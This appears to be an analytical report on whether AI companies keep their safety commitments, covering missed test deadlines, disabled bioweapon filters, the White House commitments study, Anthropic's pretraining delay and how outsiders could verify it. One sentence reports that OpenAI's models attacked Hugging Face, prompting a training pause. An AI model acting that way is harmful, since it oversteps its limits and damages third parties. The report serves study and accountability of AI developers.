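- Uncheckable: no public evidence settles the matter.

An overdue promise counts as broken until the company fulfils it and as late from then on, so every mark needs a date.

A commitment can be sincere and still be uncheckable. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. He may well mean it, but outsiders can't observe what a company's leaders believe.

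A company can also keep a promise without making anyone safer. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) noted in the *International AI Safety Report* that it is often uncertain how well current measures prevent harm, and that skilled attackers given ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time.

### Promises and their records

| Promise | Public record | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: test its models every three months (2023 policy) | It finished a round three days late in 2024 | Late |
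| Anthropic: bring out a model's abilities properly in tests (2023 policy) | Some tests lacked basic techniques | Broken in part |
| Anthropic: test with a sixfold safety buffer (2023 policy) | It had not designed its tests in one subject to establish the buffer | Broken |
| Anthropic: use the autonomy tests named in the policy, or amend it (2023 policy) | It used different tests without amending the policy | Arguable, because the wording was ambiguous |
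| Google: publish a report on each significant new model (White House commitments, 2023) | Gemini 2.5 Pro came out on 25 March 2025 and its model card on 16 April | Late, if the report was due at release |
| xAI: revise its draft policy within three months, by 10 May 2025 | It published the policy on 20 August | Late |
| Anthropic: write a sabotage risk report for any model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5 | It published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 | Kept |
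| Anthropic: maintain its filters against biological weapons | The filters were off for 133 million contractor exchanges | Broken, unless an approved exemption covered them |
| Anthropic: finish the first phase of its "moonshot" security projects by 30 September 2026 | On 19 October it said it had "broadly achieved" the substantive parts | Mostly kept, by its own account |

Anthropic itself disclosed the lapses in the first four rows in October 2024, after reviewing its first year under the policy, and judged that all of them posed minimal risk. That is easy to accept for a three-day delay, but less so for the missing test techniques. These included chain-of-thought prompting (asking the model to reason step by step) and best-of-N (letting it try several times and keeping the best answer). A model that succeeds at a dangerous task in 20% of single attempts would succeed at least once in ten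 independent attempts about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models, and said it now tracks these gaps.

Google's case depends on what counts as a release. The company called Gemini 2.5 Pro its most intelligent model when making it available to the public, but did not publish the model card, its version of a system card, until 22 days later. It told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that a card would follow once the model was generally available. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting them and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked the model. Google has a point about the wording, because the White House commitment set no date for the report, but the public was already using the model before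 the card appeared. A drafter can prevent this dispute by making the report due on the first day the public can use a model, whatever the company calls the release.

xAI had promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. As the summit opened, it released a draft that covered only future models it was not yet developing, and said a revised version would follow within three months. It published that version 102 days after the deadline.

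The largest lapse in the table is public because Anthropic reported it. According to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026), the company disclosed in its August Risk Report that the filters had been off for 133 million exchanges over 11 months, or roughly 400,000 a day. Contractors are probably less likely than anonymous users to be looking for a weapon, and Anthropic's policy allows it to let some users bypass the filters. The mark therefore depends on whether someone approved an exemption for the contractors or nobody noticed that the filters were off. In the same report, Anthropic also downgraded its February verdict, so people who had relied on that verdict had too favourable a picture.

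Companies change some commitments before anyone can check whether they were met. Anthropic's safety roadmap had planned for the public copy of Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how the model should behave, to be updated within 90 days of relevant internal updates. In July 2026, Anthropic reworded the goal so that the 90 days begin when it deploys a model trained on the new text. If it revised the constitution on 1 March and deployed a model trained on it on 1 June, the deadline would move from 30 May to 30 August. The new rule is sensible, because the public mainly needs to know which text shaped the models in use. A checker should still assess the goal under both wordings and note the date of the change.

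Anthropic has the most rows in the table, partly because it makes many dated promises and publishes reviews of its own compliance. A company that promises little and never looks for lapses would have a cleaner record, so counting broken promises is a poor way to rank companies. It is fairer to compare how many of each company's promises an outsider can check, and then how many of those it kept.

### The White House commitments of 2023

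*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar check on 16 companies. Fifteen had made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. Among other things, the companies committed to attacking their own models to find weaknesses, protecting model weights and labelling AI-generated content.

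The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording, and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own documents showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 if they didn't.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83% (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple scored lowest, at 13% (four indicators). The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places. On six of the eight commitments, at least one company earned full marks. Scores were particularly low on model weight security, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies earned no points on any of the three indicators.

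A company that scored 0 didn't necessarily break its word. It may protect its weights well but keep the details secret to avoid helping thieves, and some of the 11 companies mostly don't develop models. Many of the zeros would therefore count as "uncheckable" on the four-mark scale. The researchers also relied on the companies' own documents, so a company could raise its score with a claim that nobody had tested.

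The scope of the commitments makes scoring even harder. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than the best in the industry at the time, so a signatory that had never built one could argue that the commitments did not yet apply to it. The scores also cannot show whether any company changed its behaviour because of the commitments.

Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making commitments, saying what they did about each. Six companies signed an accord at the White House in September 2026, so under this proposal they would report by the end of March 2027.

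### When a company does more than it promised

The Future of Life Institute noted in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development. But they attached heavy conditions, and no company had committed to moving first. That same month, OpenAI paused model training after its models attacked Hugging Face, although no clause required it to. Sam Altman said the breach had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's measures in November went more clearly beyond its written policy, because no incident had prompted them.

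Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the initial stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. It also adopted a waiting period "as an experiment". For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier of capabilities, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable.

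Anthropic used the delay to move more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety-related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

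#### Whether a rule required it

Anthropic's published policy did not require either step. Version 3.4 commits the company to delay in two scenarios, and neither seems to have applied. Amodei claimed no clear lead, writing that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and he described the steps as "voluntary and unilateral", not as a response to competitors' safety measures. The safety roadmap could not have required the steps either, since its goals are non-binding, as Williams and Freund point out. Anthropic had clarified in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause even when the policy didn't require it.

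Amodei hopes to formalise the steps over time, but Anthropic had not added them to its policy by 2 December. Anthropic therefore doesn't need its board's approval to end them, though it would if they were commitments in the policy.

| Measure | Who can end it under the published policy | What outsiders can see | What would settle any doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delayed to January or later | Managers | Very little | An evaluator's statement of when the run began |
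| 14-day wait before capabilities research | Managers | Very little, because training dates are usually private | Logs showing when training ended and when researchers first used the model |
| No general release of new frontier models | Managers | Whether a new model goes on sale | The same |
| More than 100 staff moved to safety work | Managers | Job titles, at best | Staffing records |

#### What outsiders can verify

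A reader replying to StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked how anyone could tell whether the pause was real. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend those weeks on later stages of training anyway. From outside, a real pause and a normal gap between runs would look the same. Another reader replied that someone would blow the whistle on a fake pause. That is plausible, but it depends on staff knowing the original schedule and being willing to report the deception.

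METR is better placed to find out when a pretraining run began. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team access like an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic can still require the team to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic gave computing and training information as examples of what it considers commercially sensitive, and that information would show when a run began. METR could avoid redaction by publishing a single sentence confirming that Anthropic started no pretraining run above an agreed size before January.

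Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that monitoring works in banking because governments can impose serious penalties. METR can't fine anyone, but Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so a published finding that the company had misdescribed the delay could lead to claims from investors.

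#### How much difference the measures make

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) estimated the effects with a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
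| 60-to-90-day wait, as Amodei recommends for legislation | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The same modelling suggests that the pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, mainly because other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate, and all these figures are very uncertain. They also measure only lost time, whereas Anthropic delayed the run mainly to improve security and alignment. A better-protected model could justify the delay even if it arrived only days later.

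Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14-day offer so inadequate it nearly left him speechless. His example assumes six more generations of Claude. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days even if all capabilities research stopped during each one, and in practice Anthropic can carry on with its older models.

The Straits Times saw the gap between 14 days and the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends as a sign of commercial pressure. But investors didn't obviously object to the caution. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), although one day's price can't show why people bought.

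Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had responded to earlier temporary slowdowns by calling for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions" (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic could make the 14-day wait more predictable by adding a short clause to its policy. The clause would have to define which models advance the frontier, when training counts as finished, which research has to wait and who may grant an exception. Without those definitions, a team could use a new model to speed up its general software work during the wait and reasonably disagree with an evaluator about whether that was capabilities research.

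### Safety work without a written rule

Anthropic's November measures came from its leadership. Where companies have few rules, safety and ethics work more often depends on people with much less power. Most of the interview and survey research on this concerns fairness and ethics in ordinary AI products, so it may not fully apply to catastrophic risk.

In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed people whose job was to bring ethics into product development at technology companies. They found that companies' policies had become detached from their practices and results. Staff struggled to get attention for ethics in organisations centred on product launches, and managers rewarded what they could measure, which seldom included ethics. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the personal relationships these staff relied on to do their work. Staff who raised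 problems took considerable personal risks.

Bogdana Rakova and colleagues reported a similar pattern in *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), based on 26 interviews. Companies often acted only after outside pressure, such as bad press, and individuals who cared about responsible AI did much of the work. David Widder and colleagues, in *It's about Power* (2023), surveyed 115 software engineers and others in the field and interviewed 21. Many had noticed an ethical problem but lacked the power to fix it, and worries about their jobs or immigration status made some reluctant to push for a fix.

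These studies rely on people who agreed to talk, and those with a grievance may have been more willing to talk. Still, their accounts resemble what AIWI heard from insiders at AI companies about reporting concerns. When a company says it handles a risk informally, these accounts suggest checking whether the work depends on one person and stops when that person leaves or changes teams.

Companies can also influence each other informally. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Good practices could spread this way without a written rule, but the evidence is one chief executive's recollection, and a company could drop a practice once recruits stopped asking about it.

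### What a written rule adds and what it costs

Writing a promise down makes it harder to misstate later, whether by mistake or on purpose. In July 2026, Anthropic changed the deadline for its moonshot projects from 15 to 30 September. Its public archive showed that the goal it set in May had said 30 September, and that 15 September was a typing error. Without the archive, outsiders would have had only Anthropic's word that it wasn't giving itself two more weeks.

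Rules can also make decisions more consistent. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an insurance company where underwriters separately priced the same cases. Executives expected two quotes to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%. Two safety reviewers without agreed criteria may well disagree just as much about whether a model is ready. A written rule helps only if it is specific, since a phrase like "sufficiently minimize" leaves reviewers almost as free to disagree as they would be with no rule.

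A written policy may help staff most by giving them grounds to object. An employee who thinks a launch is rushed can point to an unfinished test that the policy requires, and so ask the company to follow its own rule instead of just offering an opinion. Michael Madaio and colleagues worked with 48 practitioners to design a checklist for fairness in AI, and reported in 2020 that such lists could turn ad hoc efforts into a regular process and give individual advocates more influence.

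The evidence from medicine is firmer. In a project to reduce bloodstream infections in Michigan's intensive care units, hospitals adopted a short list of precautions for inserting catheters, and staff could stop a doctor who skipped one, except in an emergency. The median infection rate fell from 2.7 per 1,000 catheter-days to zero within three months, according to a 2006 paper by Peter Pronovost and colleagues. The hospitals made other changes at the same time, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to the staff's power to object.

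Written policies can be too rigid, as Anthropic found in its 2024 review. Its policy named particular tests of autonomy as placeholders, and staff arguably broke the policy by replacing them with tests they considered better. Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of compliance. The tracking matters as much as the flexibility, because a company that only loosened its rules would find fewer breaches even if its conduct had not improved.

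Another drawback is box-ticking, which means completing the form without doing what the form is for. The practitioners in Madaio and colleagues' study worried about this too. Surgical checklists suggest how much it can matter. When eight hospitals around the world introduced one in a pilot study published in 2009, the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. Ontario then told its hospitals to use such checklists, and they reported doing so in nearly all operations. But a 2014 study of 101 of those hospitals found that the death rate had fallen only from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could have been chance. Staff may have ticked the boxes without having the conversations the checklist was meant to prompt. Ontario's death rate was also lower to begin with, so there was less room for improvement.

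An AI developer can reduce both problems by choosing what to set in writing. Deadlines, pass marks and the names of people who can stop a launch are worth setting, because people forget or argue about them under pressure. Test methods change faster, so the policy can let staff replace a test as long as they record the reason before they see the new result. To catch box-ticking, an auditor can pick a few completed forms and ask the people who signed them what they checked and what would have made them refuse to sign.
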